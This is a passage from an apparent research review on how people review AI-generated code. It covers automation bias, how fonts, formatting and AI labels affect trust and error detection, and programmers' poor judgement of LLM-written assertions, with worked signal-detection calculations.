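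The difficult font also led fewer people to correctly answer an ordinary question with no mistake in it. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* attributes both results to people who struggled with the font relying less on the first answer that came to mind, which was wrong for the Moses question but right for the ordinary one. The font seems to have made them more doubtful in general, without making them better at telling which questions contained a mistake.

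The tradeoff between missed errors and false alarms depends on how common errors are. Suppose a difficult font cuts the share of people who miss a wrong fact by 35 percentage points, as in the Moses experiment, and makes them wrongly doubt another 10% of the sound material (an invented figure). In 100 changes, 5 of which contain a wrong fact, reviewers would catch about two more errors and raise nine or ten more false alarms. A team might accept this, since a false alarm may take a few minutes to check and a wrong price may do much more harm. But reviewers who raise five false alarms for every extra error they catch may start to ignore their doubts.

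### Do difficult fonts make people think harder?

If making text harder to read reliably made people more careful, there would be a case for presenting AI-generated code in a less polished form. The best-known evidence for this effect came from Alter and colleagues (2007), who gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the students who read the puzzles in a normal font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a hard-to-read font.

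Meyer and colleagues (2015) combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that a difficult font had no effect on the share of correct answers. It also didn't help in any of the groups or settings they checked, including people with higher cognitive ability. Many Labs 2 (2018), in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, tested another claim from the 2007 paper, that a difficult font improves logical reasoning, and also found no benefit.

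Meyer and colleagues found that difficult fonts made people slightly slower. People can take longer on a problem because the letters are hard to make out, so the time a reviewer spends on code does not by itself show how carefully they checked it.

These failures cast doubt on the Moses result, though they don't directly refute it, since noticing a wrong name is a different task from solving a puzzle. Song and Schwarz's explanation relies on the same idea, that difficulty makes people distrust their first answer, and that idea failed when researchers tested it on much larger samples. The 35-point difference is therefore weak evidence that rougher-looking code would help reviewers. The failures have less bearing on Reber and Schwarz's finding, because legibility can make a statement seem truer even if illegibility doesn't make anyone reason better.

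Untidy code, unlike a difficult font, can also confuse people about the program's logic. So even if a little difficulty helped reviewers notice a wrong constant, making the code untidy would be a poor way to create that difficulty.

### Formatting and errors in spreadsheets

Spreadsheets resemble code more closely than trivia questions do. They contain formulas and constants, people rely on them for decisions, and a wrong number can look like a right one. Reithel, Nichols and Robinson (2007) showed people small and large spreadsheets, formatted either plainly or carefully, and asked how confident they were in each. Confidence was modest for three of the four combinations and much higher for the large, carefully formatted spreadsheet.

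The small, well-formatted spreadsheet got no such boost, so formatting alone was evidently not enough. Perhaps people took size and polish together as a sign of how much work had gone into the spreadsheet. If so, they drew the wrong conclusion about errors, since a larger spreadsheet has more places for them. If each formula had a 1% chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with 50 formulas would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one error, and one with 500 would almost certainly contain one. AI agents can produce large, polished changes in minutes, so neither size nor polish is much evidence of work any more.

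Reithel and colleagues' measurements of confidence support the claim about ratings. Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues measured error detection in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1996) by asking 113 MBA students to look for eight seeded errors in a one-page spreadsheet. Four groups received an ordinary version, on paper or on screen, with or without the formulas. A fifth group received a printout with each formula in small type beneath its result.

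The students found only about half of the errors, even though finding errors was their whole task. Those who worked on paper found more errors than those who worked on screen, but took longer. Students who could see the spreadsheet's formulas did not do discernibly better than students who saw only the numbers. The special printout did not help them find errors either, although it seemed to reduce the number of correct items they marked as errors.

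This experiment shows that people miss many errors in an ordinary document even when AI isn't involved. It can't show that polish hides errors, because it didn't compare a tidy spreadsheet with a messy one. It also gives us reason not to expect too much from showing reviewers more information. The students may have ignored the formulas, or the errors they found may have been visible in the numbers alone.

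Students may have found more errors on paper because they spent more time, or because paper made it easier to compare distant parts of the sheet. With 113 people in five groups, or about 23 in each, a modest effect of the formulas could have gone undetected.

In the experiments in *Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016), participants changed a spreadsheet and then rated how sure they were that it gave correct results. Those who used the Spreadsheet Guardian tool, which automatically runs checks that users have written, judged their spreadsheet's correctness much more realistically than the control groups did. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it only suggests that overconfidence in a spreadsheet depends on more than how the spreadsheet looks.

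### Accepting suggestions from a machine

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment on automation bias described here. Its task resembles looking up an embedded fact, though the experiment involved neither code nor expert reviewers. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A sentence above each table gave a figure for a particular year and category "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves to control the errors. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

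Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group accepted more wrong suggestions and rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was similar, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work had mainly made people less willing to object. The same can happen in code review if reviewers feel they must supply the right constant before questioning the one in the diff.

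About 1,200 participants had also answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions, while sceptics were more accurate overall, although they raised more false alarms. This is consistent with automation bias, but some other difference between the groups could explain it. The study did not show any group the same suggestions attributed to a person, which would have been a more direct test.

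Some participants saw three correct suggestions first and others saw three incorrect ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the rest. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help either. Both results count against the simple idea that people relax once a machine seems reliable. But a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Three suggestions may be too few for people to judge a system's reliability, whereas a programmer may have seen an AI agent get hundreds of constants right.

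For embedded facts, the most informative result is that detection depended on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of the suggestions with a slip such as two swapped digits and about 77% of those that gave a real number from the wrong row or column of the table, but only 31% when they had to apply the rules about which emissions count. Every suggestion had the same wording and tidy layout, so presentation can't explain the difference. What participants had to know or work out must have mattered more, although each type of error appeared in only a few of the ten tables.

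This fits the rival explanation that people miss wrong facts because nothing in front of them makes the error visible, but it also suggests that showing them the relevant information may not be enough. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, and people still did badly when they had to interpret a rule first. They did well when they could compare one number with another. Reviewers could make that kind of comparison with a currency table that lists three decimals for the dinar, but they would have to interpret a long contract to check which of two payment services receives the amount.

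Participants' total time on the task had almost no correlation with their accuracy. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on right ones, so they did not generally slow down for errors. When Beck and colleagues divided participants into four groups by speed and adjusted for other characteristics, the slower groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones.

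### Bad advice followed and good advice ignored

People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

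In the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups and estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets had more training in both AI and military decisions, but they also took the survey three years after the public, so training may not explain the whole difference.

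Both groups probably rejected good advice less often than the reported rates of 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public, which are far higher than the rates for following bad advice. The researchers counted a rejection whenever a participant did not switch after correct advice. They describe the analysis as covering advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals suggest it also included advice that agreed. With 236 cadets, five easier trials each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, about 524 trials should have had AI advice of any kind, and the analysis contains 516. Many of the "rejections" were therefore probably cases in which the participant was already right and the advice agreed.

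Whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human made little difference. Cadets switched in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, and the public switched in 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was significant. But the cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). This description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a surface cue. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as well-judged trust, and it would be sensible outside the laboratory, where testing is usually a sign of reliability.

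Participants in this experiment also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Code reviewers normally see the finished code first, and few would write down the number of decimals they expect for each currency before opening the diff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that people rely more on an AI recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. The low rates among the cadets may therefore understate the rates in code review.

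Ziadeh and Knoche also tried to explain why studies of automation bias disagree. In their review, nine studies found it and four did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used experts, but on tasks that were not part of their jobs. The rest of the nine used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on realistic tasks.

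Thirteen studies is a small number, and expertise and realism changed together, so the review can't show which of them protects people. Still, it is a reason not to apply results from online workers directly to professional programmers, who review code as part of their job and may have to repair it later. Their expertise probably protects them better on some facts than on others. A programmer with twenty years of Python may spot an invented method at once but know as little about the Kuwaiti dinar as the participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment knew about emissions accounting.

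## Experiments on how labels and presentation change the way code is reviewed

Studies that use trivia questions or emissions tables can only suggest how a programmer will treat a diff. Several research groups have shown programmers code and changed either how it looked or what the programmers believed about its author. In practice the two go together, since an AI agent's code tends to be tidy and the reviewer often knows that an agent wrote it. Researchers have to separate them because they can affect reviewers' judgments in opposite directions. The ratings below are invented and use a seven-point scale.

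| | Reviewer believes a person wrote it | Reviewer believes an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tidy code** | 6 | 5 |
| **Untidy code** | 4 | 3 |

In this example, tidiness raises a rating by two points and the AI label lowers it by one. Researchers who changed only the label on tidy code would find that people rate AI code lower. They might conclude that tidiness doesn't mislead reviewers, even though it affects ratings twice as much as the label does. If they compared a person's untidy code with an AI's tidy code, they would find a one-point difference but couldn't tell what caused it. To measure the effect of tidiness, they have to vary the tidiness and keep the label the same.

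### Working code made ugly

Gene Alarcon of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and several colleagues wanted to know when programmers trust code they reuse from somebody else. In their pilot study, *Developing a Mechanism to Study Code Trustworthiness* (Walter, Gamble and colleagues, 2017), the researchers showed 12 Java programmers 18 classes, which are self-contained units of a program. Every class compiled and worked, but the researchers had chosen or altered most of them to be poorly readable, poorly organised or both. Poorly readable classes had flaws such as inconsistent indentation, misplaced braces and names in the wrong case. Poorly organised classes had flaws such as scattered methods, needless nesting or careless error handling. The researchers removed all comments and labelled each class as coming from a reputable or an unknown source.

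The participants rated how trustworthy each class was and decided whether they would use it unchanged. The table shows how often they chose to use it. Each percentage is calculated from the paper's counts and is based on 72 decisions.

| Quality of the code | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Readability** | 78% | 63% | 58% |
| **Organisation** | 54% | 72% | 72% |

Readable code did better, as one would expect, and so did code from a reputable source (74% against 58%). But badly organised code also did better than well-organised code and got higher trust ratings. Walter and colleagues suggest that programmers are used to loose organisation and may suspect that very orderly code was written by a nervous beginner. Another possible explanation is that participants disliked something else about the well-organised code, since each combination of readability, organisation and source had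 its own Java class and only six classes were well organised. The same doubt applies to the readability result, though later work supports it.

Alarcon, Gamble and colleagues (2017) followed with two studies of professional programmers in *Application of the Heuristic-Systematic Model to Computer Code Trustworthiness*. Readability and a reputable source again raised trust in the first study, and the second had largely similar results. Trust again did not rise consistently as the code's organisation improved.

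According to a later summary in *Would You Fix This Code for Me?* (Alarcon, Walter and colleagues, 2020), programmers trusted code less when it was hard to read and came from a source with a poor reputation, yet they also spent less time on it. When code was poorly organised, they spent longer on it if it came from a reputable source.

These programmers seem to have glanced at less readable code from an unknown source, rejected it and moved on. If polish made reviewers relax, they should have spent longer on the less readable code. Quick rejection was easy because they were choosing code to reuse and didn't need any particular class, whereas a code reviewer usually has to work with the author until the change is acceptable. The time effect is also fragile, since the main effects on time were not significant in the second of the two studies, which ran online.

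Comments, like layout, can influence trust. In a 2018 experiment by Alarcon and colleagues, also summarised in *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, programmers trusted working code less and were less willing to reuse it when the researchers had changed only the comments.

By contrast, in a more recent eye-tracking experiment, Willis, Jessup and colleagues (2024) found that programmers looked more often and for longer at degraded Java code (*Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort, Trustworthiness Perceptions, and Reuse Intentions*). A dataset record that seems to belong to the same experiment, *Using Eye-Tracking Data*, lists 52 participants and reports no significant difference in their trust or their willingness to reuse the code. Programmers have spent less time on degraded code in one experiment, more in another and no clearly different amount in a third.

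Even where untidy code got more attention, much of that attention went to the untidiness itself. In the experiment by Willis and colleagues, names in the wrong case and badly placed declarations attracted the most attention. A wrong constant in the same file would not stand out in this way.

The classes that Alarcon's group used all worked, so participants had no functional errors to miss. According to Walter and colleagues, an older experiment by Albayrak and Davenport (2010), *Impact of Maintainability Defects on Code Inspections*, found that badly formatted code led people to detect fewer functional defects and raise more false alarms. This suggests that tidy formatting helps reviewers, at least with errors they can find by reading. It may not help much with errors like the dinar one, which reading alone can't reveal.

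### Repairs by a person and by a program

*Would You Fix This Code for Me?* reports an experiment that changed the named author and the code together. In it, 51 programmers judged repairs to C programs, with the old and new versions side by side. Some were told that the repairs came from "Bill", an experienced programmer, and saw real human repairs. The others were told that the repairs came from GenProg and saw real GenProg repairs. GenProg is an older repair program that does not use a language model. It inserts, deletes and replaces statements, using code from elsewhere in the same program, until the tests pass.

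All the repairs passed their tests, but the human ones scored 5.02 out of 7 for trustworthiness and GenProg's scored 3.95. Participants would have used about 76% of the human repairs and 41% of GenProg's. The researchers left one of the five repairs out of these figures after seeing an unusual result for it.

GenProg's repairs often look odd to programmers, so the label and the look of the code may both have contributed to the gap. The label probably had some effect of its own, because participants were less willing to rely on GenProg even before they saw its work. In an earlier experiment, Ryan and colleagues (2019) used only GenProg repairs but attributed some of them to a person. Participants trusted the supposed person less after seeing the repairs, while their trust in GenProg stayed about the same. They apparently expected a person's code to look more natural. If reviewers judge code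 against what they expect from its author, tidiness might impress them less once they expect it from every AI agent, but none of these experiments tested this.

The experiment with Bill and GenProg also varied whether the files had header comments, which made no difference to trust or use. But these comments described the program as a whole, and participants may not have read them, so the result has little bearing on an AI agent's comments about the lines under review.

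### What an AI label does to identical code

Researchers can isolate the effect of a label by changing it while keeping the code the same. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram and colleagues (2020) took patches from automatic repair tools and presented some of them as human work. According to Khojah and colleagues, reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. Focusing on the tests could help catch faulty logic, but it would miss a wrong constant if the test's expected value came from the same code.

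Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review Using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, also scanned reviewers' brains. Participants rejected patches labelled as machine-made more often than those labelled as human-written. They also acknowledged a bias against machines, roughly three times as large as their gender bias. The label described a machine working entirely alone, and the study predates the wide use of language models for coding.

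In a more recent study, Khojah and colleagues had 32 practitioners from 20 organisations review code. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. The code came from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so people had written all of it. The researchers added faults and clumsy passages. In two of the files, they labelled one or two passages as the work of an invented AI tool called CodeForgeAI. The label gave a date and the supposed prompt, and the editor highlighted the passage. Other participants reviewed the same passages without the label.

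Reviewers' eyes generally rested longer on the labelled passages, although the difference was negligible for short, simple ones. The time rose from about 15 to 20 seconds on a six-line passage with nested conditions, and from about 25 to 40 seconds on a 25-line passage. The jumps between rests stayed the same length, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as reading for longer but no more thoroughly. That interpretation may be too strict, because someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace will make jumps of the same length but has arguably checked it more thoroughly than someone who reads it once.

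The labelled version also included the prompt, which the unlabelled version lacked. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt, and some of them looked back and forth between it and the code to check whether the tool had done what it was asked. Part of the extra time may therefore reflect use of the prompt rather than suspicion of AI.

One of the passages contained an embedded fact, the 273.15 in a function that converts Celsius to Kelvin. The function was five lines long and followed the pattern of its neighbours, and Khojah and colleagues use it as their example of simple code. Embedded facts often appear in simple code like this. If an AI label mainly draws reviewers' attention to complicated code, it will do very little to help them catch a wrong entry in a currency table.

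### Disclosed AI use and job titles at Microsoft

The largest of these label experiments found no effect of an AI label. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code (1,788 reviews in total). A line in the commit message, the short description that accompanies a change, stated whether the author had used AI to help write the code. The page also gave the author's job title, either Level 1 (the most junior grade) or Principal. The researchers randomized which labels appeared on each piece of code for each participant.

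The AI line did not detectably change ratings of the code, ratings of the author or the number of comments. Its estimated effect on the author's perceived competence was −0.034 (95% confidence interval −0.130 to +0.061) on a scale where one unit is roughly a standard deviation, so any penalty in this setting was probably small.

The job title did affect the ratings. Engineers rated the author's competence 0.178 higher and the code 0.148 higher when the title was Principal. These effects are also small, but the code was identical, and engineers found it more readable under the senior title. A label can therefore change how polished code seems, so reviewers' readability ratings are a poor measure of polish.

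The job title was more conspicuous than the AI label. It stayed at the top of the page beside a name and picture, while the AI line came at the end of the commit message. The first question after each review, just before the rating questions, asked for the author's level, and no question asked whether the author had used AI. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check who had noticed the AI line, so the experiment can't show that reviewers who notice an AI label ignore it. Some participants clearly did notice it, since their optional feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 cases with the label and in 7 of 236 without it.

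*Competence Penalty Is a Barrier to the Adoption of New Technology* (Gai, Hou and Tu, 2025) did find a penalty at a large Chinese technology company. Butler and colleagues report that reviewers there rated engineers who had used AI 9% less competent, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI (0.46, against 0.02 among adopters). At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used AI to generate code at least occasionally.

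Familiarity with AI would explain both results and would imply that the penalty shrinks as more programmers use AI. But early adopters may have thought well of AI from the start, in which case using it would not necessarily change other programmers' opinion of code written with it.

The seniority effect may also occur in ordinary work. Butler and colleagues cite an analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google, in which senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of receiving strong pushback than junior ones. Senior engineers may write better code, but Butler and colleagues suggest, from a very rough calculation, that a third of the difference could be bias. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) found that seniority had no effect on 37 students' decisions to accept code, but their paper gives two incompatible descriptions of the experiment, so the result deserves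 little weight.

The label experiments offer little support for the prediction that automation bias makes reviewers check machine-labelled code less. Reviewers looked at machine-labelled code for longer in Khojah and colleagues' experiment, rejected it more often in Huang and colleagues', and left about as many comments on it at Microsoft. The closest result to lighter checking is the shift from code to tests that Bertram and colleagues observed, but those reviewers may have checked in a different place rather than checked less. However, a label also works as a warning, so a reviewer who has just read that AI wrote a passage may be more alert than one who has spent months approving an agent's changes.

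### Where the extra time goes

The extra seconds reviewers spent on labelled code would matter most if they helped reviewers find more errors, but Khojah and colleagues didn't count who found which of the added faults. They told participants that their performance would not be assessed. The interviews give some reason to doubt that the extra time would have helped reviewers catch errors in embedded facts.

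One test manager trusted AI more than people to get the logic right, but expected its code to be of lower quality. This person reported paying little attention to labelled code unless there was time to spare, yet spent longer on it than on the unlabelled code and concentrated on its quality. Participants who distrusted AI tended to check the logic instead. Neither habit would lead a reviewer to look up a fact such as how many decimal places the dinar has.

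Reviewers' accounts of what they check can be unreliable, as the test manager's answers illustrate. In Khojah and colleagues' study, 20 of 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code, but even they tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention. In a 2019 eye-tracking study by Ford and colleagues, cited by Butler and colleagues, every participant looked at the author's picture on a pull request, but only 2% reported doing so.

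The time people spend reading code also depends on how hard it is to read, as with difficult fonts. Khojah and colleagues cite an experiment by Park and colleagues (2024) in which logical errors did not affect how long people took, but people spent less time looking at code with less nesting. They also cite a study by Chandrika and colleagues (2017), which found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. Looking longer may help people find a bug, but someone who has found one will also keep looking at it to work out what is wrong.

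The Microsoft experiment could have provided better evidence, because three of its four pieces of code contained a total of eight seeded errors. Butler and colleagues report how many comments people left, but not how many of the errors those comments identified. A reviewer could find at least some of the errors by reasoning alone. For example, one routine for adding long numbers carried a digit only when a column added up to more than ten, so it failed when the sum was exactly ten.

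Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, measured how many bugs participants repaired, not how many they detected. They gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java programs containing faulty code from Copilot, and told half of them that Copilot had written that code. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average, and the other group fixed 44.6% (p = 0.042). The informed participants also looked at the material for longer, about 254 seconds per task compared with 207, and reported more effort.

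More time was associated with more success here, but may not have caused it. The informed participants seem to have used Copilot more often during the task, which could have helped them repair bugs that both groups had noticed. Tang and colleagues suggest that these participants paid closer attention to the prompts, which appeared as comments in the code. But in their data, the informed group spent more time on code relative to comments, which suggests the opposite. With 14 people in each group and many comparisons, a p-value just below 0.05 is also weak evidence.

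Both groups worked with the same code, so polish can't explain the difference between them. Eleven of the 28 participants praised the code's style and readability, and 11 of the 14 who had not been told about Copilot didn't realise that AI had written it. The experiment suggests that a label can help reviewers when the code's appearance doesn't reveal its origin. Tang and colleagues would have needed a rougher version of the same programs to find out whether the polish had hidden any bugs.

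Some of the bugs were wrong values, so this experiment is especially relevant to embedded facts. For example, in a program for managing a zoo, Copilot had given lions the wrong default conservation status. Participants could not use the internet, but the task instructions listed the correct default values. A reviewer who sees only the diff with the dinar error has no such reference. The informed group spent less time reading these instructions than the other group, about 49 seconds per task compared with 67, so its higher success rate probably did not come from looking up more values.

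## Experiments that count the errors people miss in AI-generated code

The experiments with author labels mostly measured ratings, reading time or repairs. Several other experiments counted how often people accepted AI output with a known error, or measured something close to it. One of these also recorded how often people rejected correct items, which makes it possible to distinguish difficulty spotting errors from a tendency to approve.

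### Judging assertions written by a language model

An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and stops the program if the condition is false. Some researchers hope that assertions will make AI-generated code easier to review. A language model would write a short assertion stating what a function should return, and the developer would check that instead of the whole function. This works only if developers can tell a correct assertion from a wrong one. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can.

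Kaufman and colleagues used 26 short Python functions from HumanEval, a set of programming problems that OpenAI published for testing language models. Each function came with one correct and one incorrect assertion, which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would reject at least one right answer. The researchers left out trivial assertions and those with syntax errors, so every incorrect assertion was valid Python with a mistake in its logic. The 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, judged up to ten assertions each and could assume the function itself was correct.

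Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which gives a false alarm rate of 26% and a false approval rate of 51%. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was right and whether or not they judged it correctly. Those with more programming experience, better Python skills or more practice with assertions were no more accurate.

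One of the functions, `common`, takes two lists and returns the values they share, sorted and without repeats. With clearer variable names, its wrong assertion looks like this:

```python
assert result == sorted(
    [x for x in first if x in second and result.count(x) == 1]
)
```

The assertion goes through the first list, keeps every value that is also in the second, and compares the sorted values with the function's result. The condition at the end doesn't remove repeats, although it seems to, because it counts how often a value occurs in `result`, where every value occurs exactly once. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the assertion compares this with `[1, 1]`, and the program stops.

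Only 10% of the participants who judged this assertion rejected it. Neither of the two examples in the function's documentation has a repeated value in the first list, so trying them would not have exposed the error. Readers have to think of such a case themselves. However, this is a logical error rather than a factual one.

### Separating ability from leaning

A person who approved every assertion would score 100% on the correct ones and 0% on the wrong ones without being able to tell them apart. The gap between 74% and 49% therefore gives some indication of how willing participants were to approve assertions, but it doesn't measure how well they could distinguish correct assertions from wrong ones. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure the two separately.

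In this theory, each assertion arouses some suspicion, and the reader rejects it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong assertions arouse more suspicion on average, but the amounts vary, so the bell curves for wrong and correct assertions overlap. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations. It is zero for a reader who can't tell wrong assertions from correct ones. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the centres, so a reader with a positive criterion leans towards accepting assertions.

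The results of the assertion experiment give rough values for both:

1. Participants rejected 49.0% of the wrong assertions. For slightly less than half of a bell curve to lie beyond the threshold, the threshold must be just above the centre, by 0.025 standard deviations.
2. They rejected 26.1% of the correct assertions. The threshold must therefore be 0.640 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for correct assertions.
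3. It is the same threshold in both cases, so the centres are 0.640 − 0.025 = 0.615 apart, and d′ is about 0.62.
4. The midpoint between the centres is half of 0.615, or 0.308, above the centre for correct assertions. The threshold is 0.640 − 0.308 = 0.332 beyond the midpoint, so c is about 0.33.

These figures are rough because they come from rates pooled over all participants and assertions. Some people are more suspicious than others, and pooling their answers tends to make sensitivity look lower than it is for a typical person. The calculation also assumes that both curves have the same width.

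A sensitivity of 0.62 is modest. People with this sensitivity and no lean toward accepting or rejecting would reject 62% of the wrong assertions and 38% of the correct ones. The participants missed 51% of the wrong assertions. About 13 percentage points of that came from their lean toward accepting, and the other 38 came from their limited ability to see the errors. Making them more suspicious could have recovered at most those 13 points, unless they also rejected more correct assertions than catching the remaining errors would justify.

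The same reasoning applies to tidy code. If polish only makes reviewers readier to approve, a warning could offset it by making them more cautious, though they would also raise more false alarms. A warning would do little for a reviewer who doesn't know that the Kuwaiti dinar has three decimal places. That reviewer can barely distinguish the right value from a wrong one, so extra suspicion would lead them to question a correct 3 about as often as a wrong 2.

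When errors are rare, extra suspicion would mostly produce false alarms, as with the difficult font in the Moses experiment. If only 5 in 100 assertions were wrong, participants without the lean toward accepting assertions would, on average, catch less than one more wrong assertion and reject about 11 more correct ones.

The averages don't show how widely results varied between functions. Kaufman and colleagues report separate results for five functions: the three with the largest gap between accuracy on correct and incorrect assertions, and the two with the smallest. The table restates their figures as rejection rates.

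| Function | Rejected the wrong assertion | Rejected the correct assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 10% | 8% |
| `has_close_elements` | 18% | 23% |
| `match_parens` | 82% | 82% |
| `choose_num` | 60% | 39% |
| `any_int` | 75% | 18% |

For the first three functions, participants rejected the wrong assertion about as often as the correct one, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Yet they nearly always accepted the assertions for `common` and nearly always rejected those for `match_parens`. Something other than correctness made these assertions seem right or wrong, but the experiment doesn't show what. The individual percentages are also imprecise, because each assertion received only about 14 judgements.

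Kaufman and colleagues offer two explanations for the overall lean toward answering "correct". People may be inclined to accept what an AI system suggests, or it may be harder to establish that a logical statement is wrong than that it is right. The experiment can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because it included no human-written assertions for comparison. The second explanation seems enough to cause some lean even without trust in AI, since a person who looks for a flaw and doesn't find one will usually answer "correct".

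### How the programmers decided

To find out how people reached their judgements, Kaufman and colleagues had ten more programmers think aloud while judging assertions for the five functions in the table. Each person saw three wrong assertions and two correct ones, all with accurate comments. In 31 of the 50 cases, they read the description first and then checked the code against it.

The researchers identified five strategies for judging assertions, and participants often combined several. Some people compared the assertion with the function clause by clause, looking for a missing requirement. Some traced the data through the assertion. Some tried an example that the assertion should accept, and some tried one that might break it. Others relied on intuition, feeling that an assertion was right or wrong without checking it systematically.

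Participants often checked the easier assertions clause by clause. For example, by comparing the wrong assertion for `any_int` with the function, a participant could see that the assertion left out the requirement that all the numbers be integers. A reviewer can check an embedded fact this way only if the correct value is in view. In the earlier currency example, the description says that the function converts an amount to the currency's smallest unit, which is true of both the right table and the wrong one.

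Participants seldom looked for a counterexample before they suspected an error. They used one in 18 of the 29 cases where they thought an assertion was wrong, and in 14 of those 18 they used it to confirm an earlier impression. This may be why so few people caught the error in `common`. Only a list with a repeated value exposes it, and people who suspect nothing have little reason to try one.

In the main experiment, participants averaged 123.0 seconds on a wrong assertion when they caught the error and 97.1 seconds when they accepted it. On correct assertions, they averaged between 103 and 108 seconds whatever they answered. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that detecting an error takes effort. But participants probably spent some of the extra time working out a counterexample after they became suspicious, so making everyone spend another 26 seconds might not help those who had noticed nothing.

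Intuition was the least reliable strategy. Participants were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they used it and in 4 of the 38 where they didn't. They may have used intuition when an assertion was too hard to analyse, in which case the difficulty caused the errors.

Overall, the ten programmers were right in 39 of 50 cases, or 78%. The participants in the main experiment would have scored about 56% on the same mix of functions and assertions. Having to explain their reasoning may have made the ten more careful, because it is hard to explain why an assertion is right without checking it. But nine of the ten also had more than five years of experience, and all of them had accurate comments, so the difference is only weak evidence that explaining helped.

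### Comments that raise confidence

Kaufman and colleagues originally designed the experiment to test whether comments help. Each assertion appeared either alone or with one of four kinds of comment. An exact comment described the assertion correctly, an under-specified one omitted a requirement, an over-specified one added a requirement, and an incorrect one did both. For the correct assertion of `common`, the under-specified comment included the requirements that the values be in both lists and in order, but omitted the requirement that each appear only once.

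Kaufman and colleagues predicted in a preregistered plan that comments would improve accuracy, but they found no significant improvement, even with exact comments. The odds of a correct answer were 42% lower with under-specified comments than with exact ones (p = 0.037). Accuracy was 54.3% with under-specified comments and 62.7% with no comment, but the researchers treat that difference as anecdotal. Participants were still more confident with an under-specified comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5, p = 0.005).

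An under-specified comment may make readers feel they have understood the code. Spinellis suspected that easy code has a similar effect. The result for accuracy is less secure than the one for confidence. Kaufman and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they report the harm only for under-specified comments, even though one would expect incorrect comments to mislead people at least as much.

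The comments were the part of the experiment closest to a change in presentation, since comments help make code look finished. Participants spent between 105 and 115 seconds on assertions with comments, depending on the kind of comment, and 94 seconds on those without. This doesn't suggest that comments made them relax, though some of the extra time must have gone into reading the comments. Comments also didn't detectably change how many wrong assertions participants caught, but only about 70 judgements concerned wrong assertions without a comment. A rough calculation, treating all judgements as independent, suggests that the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect only if comments changed the detection rate by about 18 percentage points or more, so a smaller effect could easily exist.

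### Wrong answers from ChatGPT

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that style misleads programmers. The researchers put 517 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked each answer against the accepted human one and other sources such as documentation, and found that 52% contained errors, some of them factual.

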